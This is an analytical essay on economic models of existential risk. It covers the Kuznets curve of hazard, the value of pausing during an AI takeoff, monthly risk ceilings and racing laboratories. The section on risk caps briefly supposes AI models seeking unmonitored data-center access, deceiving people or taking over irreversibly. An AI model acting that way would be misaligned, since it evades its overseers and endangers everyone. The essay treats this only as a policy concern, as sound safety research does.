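*Summary* (Harris, 2023) outlines a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a "time of perils", a temporary period of high existential risk, but is not convinced by it. Thorstad objects that consumption drives the risk in Aschenbrenner's original model, while the most worrying real risks seem to come from technology. The danger of bioterrorism, for instance, grows with people's ability to synthesize and distribute biological material. A society could have that ability even if it consumed less.

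Aschenbrenner's original assumption has some logic behind it. Alex HT, a commenter on Aschenbrenner's 2019 forum post, explained that an idea does no harm until people act on it. Understanding synthetic biology is not dangerous in itself, but having many laboratories produce exotic organisms could be. Alex HT accepted that AI might be different, because once people know how to build a dangerous system, it may not matter whether they build one or a hundred.

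Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model answers Thorstad's criticism, and it partly does. The hazard now depends directly on the level of technology, and rises with it if people keep consuming the same share, x, of what they could. But because β is greater than α, the planner can always offset this rise by choosing a smaller x, without consuming less than before. If anyone with a modest laboratory could use a published method to make a deadly pathogen, a government might not be able to restore safety by reducing consumption. The disagreement is therefore about β, which nobody has measured over the range that matters.

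Thorstad also doubts that more labor will always reduce the risk. Harris gives the example of asteroids. Existing technology can reduce the danger from them a little, but reducing it further would require deflection technology, which mining companies and armed forces would probably also use, and their use of it might make a collision more likely. In such cases, safety work creates a new hazard while it reduces the old one, and a single exponent β cannot represent both effects.

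### Rivalry and underinvestment

The planner acts for the whole world. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, argued that this assumes away almost the entire problem. Such a planner would never build a nuclear arsenal, would have prepared properly for a coronavirus pandemic after SARS, and would spend far more on AI safety. Governments build dangerous weapons because they fear falling behind their rivals, and Shulman saw no reason for that fear to fade as countries get richer.

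Trammell replied that people underinvest in safety mainly because they care too little about the future and their governments care too little about other countries. He thought the first reason mattered more. If the United States valued foreigners' lives as much as those of its own citizens, it might be willing to pay around ten times as much to reduce existential risk. If it stopped discounting the future, it would pay many times more still. Shulman answered that patience can make rivalry worse, because it raises the value of controlling the future. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists recommended a preemptive war for the sake of the long run. Shulman added that people alive today have enough to lose from a catastrophe to justify plenty of spending on safety, if their governments could cooperate.

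In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the Australian politician Andrew Leigh also attributes underinvestment in safety to the fact that its benefits go partly to future generations and partly to other countries.

To see how much the second cause matters in the simulation, suppose the planner counts only a quarter of the loss from a catastrophe, as a government might if it represented a quarter of the world. The planner then waits about 70 years instead of 25 before making any sacrifice. The hazard still follows a Kuznets curve, but it peaks at around 0.45 percent a year instead of 0.18, and the chance of long-run survival drops from 65 percent to about 32.

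This calculation probably understates Shulman's point. A government that counts only its own losses still gains something from each precaution. But in an arms race, caution can leave a country worse off if its rivals are not cautious too, so a richer country might spend its extra wealth on the race.

Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have also argued that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, even by ordinary cost-benefit standards. They estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would lower the risk of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this estimate to choose a realistic β. The spending is about 0.06 percent of world consumption and lowers the risk by at least 5.4 percent, so β would have to be at least 87.

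The simulation uses a β of 2, which is why its planner can reasonably wait another 25 years. If precautions are as effective as Shulman and Thornley believe, waiting is a serious mistake, because the benefits of their program would be more than ten times its cost at the simulation's valuation of the future. An optimal planner would have started long ago. The estimate may be too generous, since it rests partly on educated guesses. But if it is right, actual policy is far from the optimum on which the Kuznets curve depends.

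Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a policy failure could weaken or even reverse the benefits of faster growth, but they think it would have to be both severe and lasting to do so. In the original draft, Aschenbrenner gave another reason to study the optimal allocation anyway. Institutions will change unpredictably over several centuries, but the optimal allocation is at least what they would be aiming for. It is also the most that even perfect institutions could achieve for a public that discounts the future.

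### How much depends on the equations

A commenter on Aschenbrenner's post worried that other readers were treating a simple model as strong evidence. The differences between the two versions suggest that the worry was fair. Both simulations start from a hazard of about 0.1 percent a year and use the same γ and discount rate, yet the probability of long-run survival is 19 percent in one and 65 percent in the other. The conditions under which humanity is doomed also changed. In the original, catastrophe could be unavoidable because the population kept growing faster than safety research could compensate. The later version drops population growth as the source of progress, and survival depends instead on whether β exceeds α.

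Both versions treat these exponents as constants. If future safety technology is much more effective than today's, someone who estimated β from the past century could wrongly conclude that catastrophe was inevitable. They could make the opposite mistake if later technologies turn out to be harder to control than nuclear weapons or pathogens. A society could also make its consumption less dangerous by choosing safer products.

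Trammell and Aschenbrenner also tested other equations. In one, people protect each dangerous activity with several independent safeguards, so every extra safeguard cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. The hazard still rises and then falls, and survival is still possible if γ is above 1. With the same growth rate and γ as before, the hazard eventually falls by 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent. They also prove, more generally, that if consumption grows without limit, the planner eventually drives the hazard toward zero. That still doesn't guarantee survival, because the hazard may fall too slowly. But when α and β are both 1, consumption stops growing even under the best possible policy, the hazard never approaches zero, and catastrophe is certain.

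The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, has also openly reviewed the paper. In July 2024 it released Benzell (2024), *Evaluation 1 of "Existential Risk and Growth"*, a second evaluation by Ioannis Bournakis, and a response from the authors. The current model dates from December 2024, after these evaluations.

The claim that richer people will pay more to avoid death is more secure than any of the survival probabilities. It explains, without many special assumptions about future inventions, how a time of perils could arise. It does not show how high the hazard will peak or whether it will fall fast enough afterwards.

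### A transition that lasts months

In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's post, the commenter riceissa asked why the graphs covered many centuries when people worried about AI usually expected the outcome to be settled within 20 to 100 years. Alex HT replied that other parameters, such as faster growth, could compress the curve into decades, but conceded that if AI arrived within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of an economic boom might never come.

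A takeoff of 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example, is shorter still. With the simulation's exponents, once the value of the future has levelled off, technology's potential output has to grow 32-fold to halve the hazard, which takes about 170 years at 2 percent growth. Even if AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, halving the hazard would take almost 12 years, and the hazard would fall by only 9 percent over an 18-month takeoff.

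Expecting to be rich soon does not make today's planner much more willing to sacrifice either. When γ is above 1, life can only get so good, so the planner already values the future at about 70 percent of its maximum. At today's consumption, the planner would start making sacrifices if the hazard rose above roughly 0.24 percent a year. Expecting unlimited wealth and perfect safety tomorrow would lower this threshold only to about 0.17 percent.

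But a planner does not have to wait for people to become richer if the danger grows. In the AI Futures Project's example, the hazard averages 7.7 percent a month, hundreds of times the level at which the simulated planner would act. People with today's incomes would have ample reason to give up much of their consumption to reduce it, so willingness to pay would not be the main obstacle. A government would still have to recognize the danger, reach agreements with its rivals and put precautions in place within a few months.

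The precautions would also have to exist before society could adopt them. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's current model, the hazard falls as soon as the planner gives up consumption. In the 2019 version, society can quickly move workers into producing existing kinds of safety goods, but scientists must first develop better safety technology, and its growth speeds up only much later. If controlling advanced AI requires methods that nobody has yet invented, a rich society worried about the risk could still run out of time to invent them.

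## Safety knowledge that lowers the hazard, and the value of a month's delay

The argument for faster development can fail if the methods for controlling a technology take a fixed number of years to arrive. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of a disastrous acceleration, the safety factor falls as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology advances. Suppose that the hazard starts at 10 percent a year, instead of the 1 percent used earlier, and that technology grows like (1 + t)^k. Then

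λ = 0.1 × (1 + t)^(k − 2).

The cumulative hazard over all time is 0.1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and infinite if k is 1 or more.

| Growth exponent k | Cumulative hazard | Chance of long-run survival | Year when technology reaches 10 times its starting level | Hazard rate in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 82% | 99 | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 61% | 17 | 0.3% |
| 1 | infinite | 0% | 9 | 1% |
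| 1.5 | infinite | 0% | 4 | 5% |

A faster world still spends less time at each level of technology. Going from 9.5 to 10.5 times the starting level takes 20 years at k = 0.5 and one year at k = 1. But the slow world gets there after a century of safety improvements, when its hazard rate is a hundredth of the fast world's at the same level. This period adds about 0.002 to the slow world's cumulative hazard and 0.01 to the fast world's.

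The assumption that safety improves with time alone is extreme. Institutions may mature as time passes, but learning to control an AI system takes research, and a delay is useful only if it gives researchers time to do it.

### Safety knowledge as a stock

Gan makes safety depend on research. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the course of the AI takeoff, and the hazard rate is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

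h(F) is the state risk of running a model of capability F for a month. Ḟ is the pace of development, in units of capability per month, and k(F) is the step risk of each unit of capability gained (unrelated to the exponent k above). S is the laboratory's stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of risk for every later model. If development stops, Ḟ is zero and only the state risk remains.

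In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory that develops AI at full speed gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research. S then grows by 0.086 a month, so each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Half of this learning comes from studying deployed models and needs no dedicated computing power. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power spent on safety, so putting all computing power into safety, 20 times the usual share, makes total learning only 2.7 times as fast.

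### What a month of delay is worth

Suppose the laboratory stops advancing capability for a short time dt, continues its safety research, and then resumes the same path at the same pace. Three quantities determine whether the pause lowers total risk:

- m is the rate at which safety knowledge grows during the pause. (In the launch models, m was the background hazard. Here it is a rate of learning.)
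- A is the hazard still ahead, meaning the cumulative hazard that remains on the original path.
- w is the hazard rate of standing still, h(F) × e^(−S).

The pause adds m × dt to safety knowledge. This lowers every later hazard by a fraction m × dt, which saves m × A × dt in total. Meanwhile the current model keeps running, which costs w × dt. The net saving per month of pause is therefore

m × A − w.

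A pause lowers the total risk if this is positive. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds w.

The waiting rule for a one-shot launch has the same form, comparing the benefit of research with the harm from waiting. In that rule the harm comes from disease, war and other causes unrelated to AI, whereas in Gan's model it comes from AI itself and so grows as AI becomes more capable.

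During a longer pause, the monthly gain and loss both shrink as knowledge accumulates. A pause of d months has the same effect as (1 − e^(−md))/m months at the initial rates. This changes the size of the net saving but not its sign, so a long pause is worthwhile whenever a short one is. A pause of any length leaves a cumulative hazard of at least w/m, because the laboratory faces some risk while it learns.

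### Putting numbers on the pause

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which proposes ways for the US government to slow AI development. In its example, good regulation could reduce the 75 percent risk of an 18-month takeoff to around 40 percent. The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff will be and how hard it is to make AI safe.

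At the start, the hazard still ahead, A, is the full 1.386. Most of it comes near the end of the takeoff, so the hazard of standing still at the start is only 0.00235 a month. The first month of a pause therefore saves

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117.

What the laboratory learns over 12 months multiplies all later hazard by e^(−12 × 0.0861), or 0.356, lowering it from 1.386 to 0.493. Running the current model during the pause adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

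Gan chose the rate of learning to produce the 40 percent figure, so it is not a finding. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The AI Futures Project's estimate also concerns a different policy, in which independent assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats this policy as equivalent to a year's pause at the start of the takeoff, but the AI Futures Project favors it partly because it would slow development late in the takeoff, when the group thinks time is most valuable. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about what an early pause would achieve.

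If a year's pause at the start lowered the risk only to 60 percent, the rate of learning would be 0.037 a month instead of 0.086, and the first month would save 0.048 instead of 0.117. A lower full-speed risk would also make a pause less valuable. At a full-speed risk of 10 percent, A and w would both be about a thirteenth as large, and the first month would save 0.009. The best time to pause would stay the same because it depends on the ratio of A to w.

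### Early and late pauses

With these inputs, an early month is worth more than a late one. The table shows the model's values at the usual rate of safety research:

| Month in which the pause starts | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saved by a month of learning (m × A) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Net saving per month | Total risk with a 12-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
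| 6 | 1.34 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 43% |
| 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 | 77% |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

Pausing becomes harmful at month 15.9, mainly because the model in use has become dangerous by then. The hazard during a pause is 37 times as high at month 16 as at the start, and it doubles by month 17. Safety knowledge gained during the pause also comes too late to reduce the hazard that has already passed, but this matters less because two thirds of the hazard is still ahead at month 16. A laboratory that pauses for a year at month 17 spends that year running a system that is likely to cause a catastrophe before safety research catches up.

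The break-even date depends only slightly on how the laboratory uses its computing power during the pause. If it moves all the computing power it was using for capability research into safety, it learns 2.2 times as fast as usual, and pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. A year's pause of this kind at the start would lower the total risk from 75 to 15 percent. If the laboratory uses all of its computing power to serve customers, it learns at half the usual rate, and pausing is worthwhile until month 14.8.

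It matters much more whether the laboratory can make its current model safer to run. In Gan's model, a pause stops development but leaves the latest system in operation. The AI Futures Project argues that a company that catches its models doing something clearly misaligned should withdraw them until it has better safeguards. If precautions like this halved the hazard of standing still, a month's pause at month 16 would lower the risk by 0.035 instead of raising it by 0.009. But a laboratory that withdraws its best models also loses their help with safety research, so m might fall along with w.

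The table also assumes that the laboratory resumes at its old pace. In practice, it would probably have more chips by then and could go faster. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. If the laboratory uses all of this growth to catch up, a year's pause at the start lowers the total risk by nearly 5 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but crossing the dangerous levels faster subtracts 0.201. After month 12.8, waiting adds more hazard than the faster crossing removes.

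However, if hurried development raises the step risk of each advance, catching up could be the riskiest part of the takeoff. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that international agreements could leave large amounts of computing power unused, which could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreements collapsed.

A steady slowdown lacks even the advantage of catching up. Suppose a regulator limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power, rather than the usual 50 percent, so the takeoff lasts 30 months. If safety research achieves nothing, the total risk rises by about 5 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer at every level of capability.

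### If stronger models make better research tools

The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late. It argues that the danger of going too fast is greater then, and that smarter AI systems could help with safety research and governance. In Bostrom's model of a launch in several phases, safety research also speeds up once the real system exists.

According to the table, a month's pause at month 12 would save as much as one at the start only if safety research had become 1.3 times as productive by then. The required multiple rises to 1.9 at month 15, 2.6 at month 16, and more than five at month 17. A moderate improvement in productivity could therefore justify delaying the pause for much of the takeoff, but only a very large one could justify delaying it until the last few weeks.

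Gan tests the idea with a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its computing power from capability research to safety research. In some cases, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff. In others, half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end because the models have changed so much.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start for the pause | Total risk if the pause starts at once | Total risk at the best start |
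|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A long wait is worthwhile only when the two effects are combined. By month 9.2, safety research is 22 percent more productive than at the start. Less development also remains, so 57 percent of what the laboratory learns then still applies to the final models, instead of 50 percent. Together, these effects give the final models 39 percent more protection, so the later pause lowers their hazard by 79 percent, whereas a pause at the start would lower it by 67 percent. The laboratory goes without the protection an early pause would provide for the first nine months, when there is little hazard to prevent.

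Gan concludes that waiting helps only when both conditions hold, but this depends on the length of the pause. If early knowledge keeps its value, a year of intensive research at the start removes almost nine tenths of the later hazard, so better research tools could remove little more. A one-month pause removes much less, so waiting for better tools can still help slightly. If productivity triples and early knowledge keeps its value, the model's equations imply that the best time to start a one-month pause is around month 11. Starting then reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.25, compared with 0.23 for starting immediately.

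A slower takeoff also favors a later pause. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months and both effects operate, the best time to begin the pause is month 26. The total risk is then 25 percent, compared with 31 percent if the pause begins at the start of the takeoff.

In most of these cases, pausing before the ideal date is at most a few percentage points worse than pausing on it. Pausing too late can be much worse than not pausing at all, as at month 17 in the baseline. The dangerous stretch is also short and hard to recognize in time, because capability doubles from about 0.3 to 0.6 between months 12 and 16. The AI Futures Project warns that a government planning to wait for a milestone might change its mind, or might not agree that AI has reached it until AI has passed more dangerous ones. These problems favor pausing somewhat before the ideal date in a model.

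### Time, effort or capability

The same slowdown can raise or lower the total risk, depending on what makes safety knowledge grow. If safety knowledge depends only on how capable AI is, stretching Gan's takeoff from 18 months to 36 adds no knowledge, and the risk rises from 75 to 88 percent, as before. If knowledge grows at the usual rate in every extra month, the risk falls to about 43 percent. If it grows at half that rate, as it would without any computing power dedicated to safety, the risk falls to about 66 percent.

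If safety knowledge depends only on capability, the argument for speed applies again. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner name faster technological solutions as one of two ways growth can lower existential risk. Some safety problems may be solved this way. For instance, a better model might follow instructions more reliably without any separate safety work. But it seems unlikely that every advance in capability would bring the means to control it.

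If safety knowledge depends on effort, a laboratory can also lower the risk without delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't delay any new capability. If customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, and the laboratory does most of the extra safety work early, the risk falls from 75 to 51 percent. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

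This advice to put safety work first is the opposite of the pattern in the growth models, where people sacrifice more for safety as they get richer. Gan attributes the difference to three assumptions. The first is that the danger ends with the takeoff, so early knowledge protects against more of it. The second is that losing a given amount of service is equally bad at any date. The third is that learning depends on the share of computing power spent on safety, not the amount. This last assumption is questionable because a laboratory's computing power grows eightfold in 18 months. If researchers learn more from large experiments than from small ones, the same share would produce more knowledge later, which would weaken the case for starting early.

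Directing effort toward safety is also hard, because safety research can advance capability too. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty telling safety research from capability research, so it suggests requiring companies to publish the research they do with computing power reserved for safety. Their competitors would then share any gain in capability.

Dario Amodei, CEO of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the value of delay depends on the models available to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that pausing AI made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that an extra year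 or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's terms, m was close to zero in 2023 and is high now. That was a reason to wait for better models, but it does not imply that waiting longer would be better still. Amodei wants to slow down now because AI has begun to speed up its own development, which could leave safety research too far behind.

In the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubts that a year or two would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI accelerates the safety research.

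In Gan's model, either position could be right, depending on the rate of learning. If the laboratory pauses at the start of the takeoff and moves its capability-research computing power into safety, at the rate Gan assumes it needs 14 or 15 months to bring the total risk down to 10 percent and 19 months to reach 5 percent. If safety research is half as productive, these times rise to 30 and 43 months. If it is a quarter as productive, reaching 10 percent takes almost six years. Amodei and Lifland could therefore agree on the risk at full speed and on the value of safety research, and still disagree about whether a short delay is enough.

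The danger may also stop rising at some level of capability, unlike Gan's h and k, which keep rising. AI systems roughly as capable as people would have few ways to overpower everyone else, especially if their developers were watching for the attempt. Developers of far more advanced systems might be able to rely on theory and methods that earlier AI helped develop. The most dangerous systems could therefore be the ones in between. Laboratories might also automate capability research before safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure. Safety knowledge would then fall furthest behind during this intermediate period.

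With a peak of this kind, the best time to pause is before the peak, when the current model is fairly safe and most of the hazard is still ahead. Pausing at the peak is most dangerous, so it is worthwhile only if safety research is very productive. After the peak, there is little hazard left for new knowledge to prevent. If later systems also become safer as they advance, faster progress lowers the total risk again.

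## Limits on monthly risk, deadlines and rival developers

A government that does not know how productive safety research will be cannot know in advance how long a slowdown needs to last. It could limit the risk that developers may take each month and let that limit determine how long the slowdown lasts.

A monthly risk limit works differently from launch approval. Anthropic has proposed a form of launch approval, with a testing regime like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under that proposal, the government could block or reverse the deployment of any model that failed its tests.

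If a regulator approves a launch only when its risk is below 1 percent, a company that launches four models a year may add up to 0.04 to the cumulative hazard each year, and a company that launches twelve may add up to 0.12. Under a limit of 1 percent a month, either company may add up to 0.12 a year, however often it launches. The total it may add still grows the longer development continues. The monthly limit also covers risk between launches, such as from a model that a company uses for its own research but never releases.

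### A cap on each company's risk

The AI Futures Project suggests starting with simple rules and moving to a monthly limit on risk later. The simplest rule is a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve outside customers. After that, the government could require companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to certain uses, such as 70 percent to customers and 25 percent to published safety research. Alternatively, it could let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group prefers a cap on the existential risk each company creates, for example less than 1 percent a month, but expects this rule to be the hardest to run well.

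The 1 percent comes from the group's example, where the risk under good regulation is 40 percent, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 0.51. Dividing that hazard among three companies over 18 months gives 0.95 percent per company per month. If the takeoff lasted 30 months and all three companies stayed at 1 percent, the total risk would be 59 percent.

The group calls its own 1 percent cap enormously high. The FAA allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. At that rate, an aircraft that flew for a month without landing would run a risk of less than one in a million, about 14,000 times lower than the group's cap. But the group thinks that even 1 percent might be very hard to achieve when AI is improving so fast.

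Under the proposal, several independent assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees, and the regulator would average their estimates. The assessors would have to judge the risk in advance, since nobody can correct a mistake after an irreversible catastrophe. They would have to predict how the company would behave, as well as its models. They would ask what the company would do if a training run produced a more capable model than expected, or if it caught a model seeking unmonitored access to its data center. They would also ask whether managers would actually follow the company's plan.

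Assessors would also need to agree on what counts as an irreversible takeover. If the threshold were a billion deaths, governments might have lost the power to intervene long before it was reached. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive being unable to turn off the company's own data center, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

Unlike a limit on computing power, a cap on risk gives companies a reason to take other precautions. If a company chose an algorithm that was safer but ten times less efficient, its assessors would lower their risk estimates. However, companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project also worries that a company could keep its near-term risk low while neglecting the long-run research that later models will require.

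### The least time a ceiling can take

Gan examines how much of that research a ceiling requires, and whether a laboratory can finish it before a deadline, which represents a foreign rival catching up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying them. Gan therefore lets each level of capability arrive up to 12 months later than it would at full speed, so a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months can last up to 30.

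The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. A laboratory developing at full speed would exceed it from month 13. By the end of the takeoff, merely running the latest model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month if nobody had done any safety research. (A hazard rate can exceed 1. At this rate, the chance of catastrophe within a month would be 94 percent.)

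That is 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge S multiplies the hazard by e^(−S), so before the takeoff ends the laboratory needs

S ≥ ln(2.82/0.0492) ≈ 4.05.

This means halving the hazard 5.8 times. If the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research, it adds 0.236 to S per month, which halves the hazard every 2.9 months. Raising S to 4.05 therefore takes at least 17.2 months. Pausing or reordering the work cannot shorten this time, because the calculation already assumes the fastest possible learning.

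The minimum of 17.2 months fits within the 30 available. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum rises to 34 months, and no plan can meet both the ceiling on monthly risk and the deadline. Both can be met only if productivity is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the assumed value. A regulator can't guarantee both without ruling out a lower figure.

Halving the ceiling adds only 2.9 months, because the hazard has to be halved one more time. With a ceiling of exactly 1 percent per company, the minimum time is 19.3 months and the minimum productivity is 0.64. The estimate of the danger affects the minimum time more. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent instead of 75 percent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the final model's hazard would be only 4.4 times the ceiling, and about six months of research could be enough.

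### Learn, then replay

These minimum times leave no computing power for developing AI, so they show only which promises are impossible. To find a promise that a laboratory could keep, Gan constructs a plan called learn-then-replay. The laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research for 12 months, then follows the full-speed capability path exactly a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent, leaving 87.5 percent for safety research.

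Under this plan, the laboratory keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. This threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because the laboratory faces step risk again once it resumes development. In the scenario, step risk is as large as state risk, so the laboratory must halve risk one more time. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan does not establish whether any plan would work.

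The plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe over the whole takeoff at a productivity of 0.69, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. At the assumed productivity, the chance is 2 percent.

This safety requires withholding all services from customers for 30 months. Gan puts their loss at 13 percent of the value of five years' services. The loss is this small because computing power and AI quality grow so fast in the model that the first two years supply only about 7 percent of the five-year value. A real company might find it hard to go without customers for two and a half years, let alone keep doubling its computing power every six months, as the model assumes.

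A regulator with better evidence could choose a plan under which customers lose fewer services. If safety research is certain to be at least as productive as assumed, the laboratory can learn for 7.5 months, then divide its computing power between capability research (21 percent), safety research (40 percent) and customers (39 percent). The total risk is again 8 percent. Customers lose 4.1 percent of their services over five years, though they still lose about half of those in the first two years.

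Both versions depend on early research protecting much stronger models. If half of what the laboratory learns at the start no longer applies by the end, learn-then-replay works only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumes.

### A low peak and a high total

Meeting a monthly ceiling does not guarantee a low total risk. A laboratory that stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would accumulate a hazard of 1.48, which corresponds to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than if it developed at full speed.

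A less extreme case is a laboratory that develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling and then slows just enough to stay there. It spends about 17 months at the ceiling, which adds 0.83 to the cumulative hazard. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reports a total risk of 65 percent for this approach. Learn-then-replay has a total risk of 2 percent under the same ceiling, with equally productive research and the same final delay. A company that wanted to release new models as early as the rules allowed would choose the first approach, despite its higher risk.

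A ceiling on monthly risk can rule out the safest pause. When safety research improves during the takeoff but early knowledge fades, the safest choice was a year's pause starting at month 9.2, with a total risk of 27 percent. Under a ceiling of 0.15 a month, that pause is too early, because the laboratory would not learn enough to keep the final models below the ceiling. The earliest pause that meets the ceiling starts at month 13.5 and has a total risk of 32 percent.

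Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit total risk directly. A budget of 0.105 for the whole takeoff, shared among all companies, would for example limit the chance of catastrophe to 10 percent. The laboratory would still need time to build the necessary knowledge, so a deadline could also make a strict budget impossible to meet.

### Fixing the risk or fixing the dates

Rules about computing power have the opposite weakness. With 7.7 percent of computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety research, the takeoff in Gan's model takes 30 months however well the safety research goes. The regulator knows the delay in advance but not the risk. Under a ceiling, the length of the delay is unknown:

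| Productivity of safety research | Delay with fixed shares of computing power | Delay with a risk ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 25 months |
| A quarter | 12 months | 52 months |

Gan compares this to the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 analysis of prices and quantities. A government can tax pollution and accept whatever amount results, or limit the amount and accept whatever meeting that limit costs. A government worried about a rival a year behind in AI could hardly tolerate a delay of 52 months, so it would probably loosen the ceiling when safety research was doing worst.

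Gan also tested the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Fixed shares lowered the total risk in every case, by 15 to 71 percentage points, and an early pause devoted to safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. The effect of a ceiling ranged from a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24. In these tests the laboratory slowed down only when the ceiling forced it to, so it spent the extra time with a model that was already dangerous.

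### When rivals share the hazard

The cumulative hazards of different developers add up. Suppose that three equal companies together create a cumulative hazard of 1.386, as in the 75 percent example. If one stops and the other two carry on, 0.924 remains, and the risk is 60 percent. The company that stopped has given up its business and still faces most of the danger. A cap on each company's hazard also doesn't limit the total, which grows with the number of companies. Three companies at 1 percent a month create a total hazard of 3 percent a month, and six create 6 percent.

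*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models why each company would keep going. In the model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. A laboratory that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three.

If the laboratories could decide together, an extra month of delay would cost them only a month's wait for their profits, which the model values at 0.25 percent. They would accept the delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A laboratory deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so its threshold is three times as high. It would also lose ground to its rivals. The full threshold is

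N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With r at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the threshold for three laboratories is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. A delay has to save 33 times as much hazard before a racing laboratory will accept it.

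| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No prize for finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule with a deadline leaves far more risk than learn-then-replay, even though the takeoff is equally long, because every laboratory in the table spends a fixed 5 percent on safety research. A long takeoff gives much less protection unless most of the computing power goes to safety.

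If only one laboratory cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. Total risk falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of the one the common rule achieves. With a smaller prize, however, a modest cut by one laboratory would lead the others to speed up.

Safety requirements that do not limit speed can also have less effect than expected. If every laboratory has to spend 25 percent on safety research, speed becomes less dangerous, so the racing laboratories raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The total risk falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent when the same requirement is combined with a common limit on speed. The paper applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on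 speed. In the model, such an accord can lower the risk but does not slow the race.

These results do not measure how much competition speeds up real AI development, because the model assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and sets the strength of competition to match. The gain from coordination also depends on how high the risk is at full speed. If that risk is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 4 percent, a fall of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

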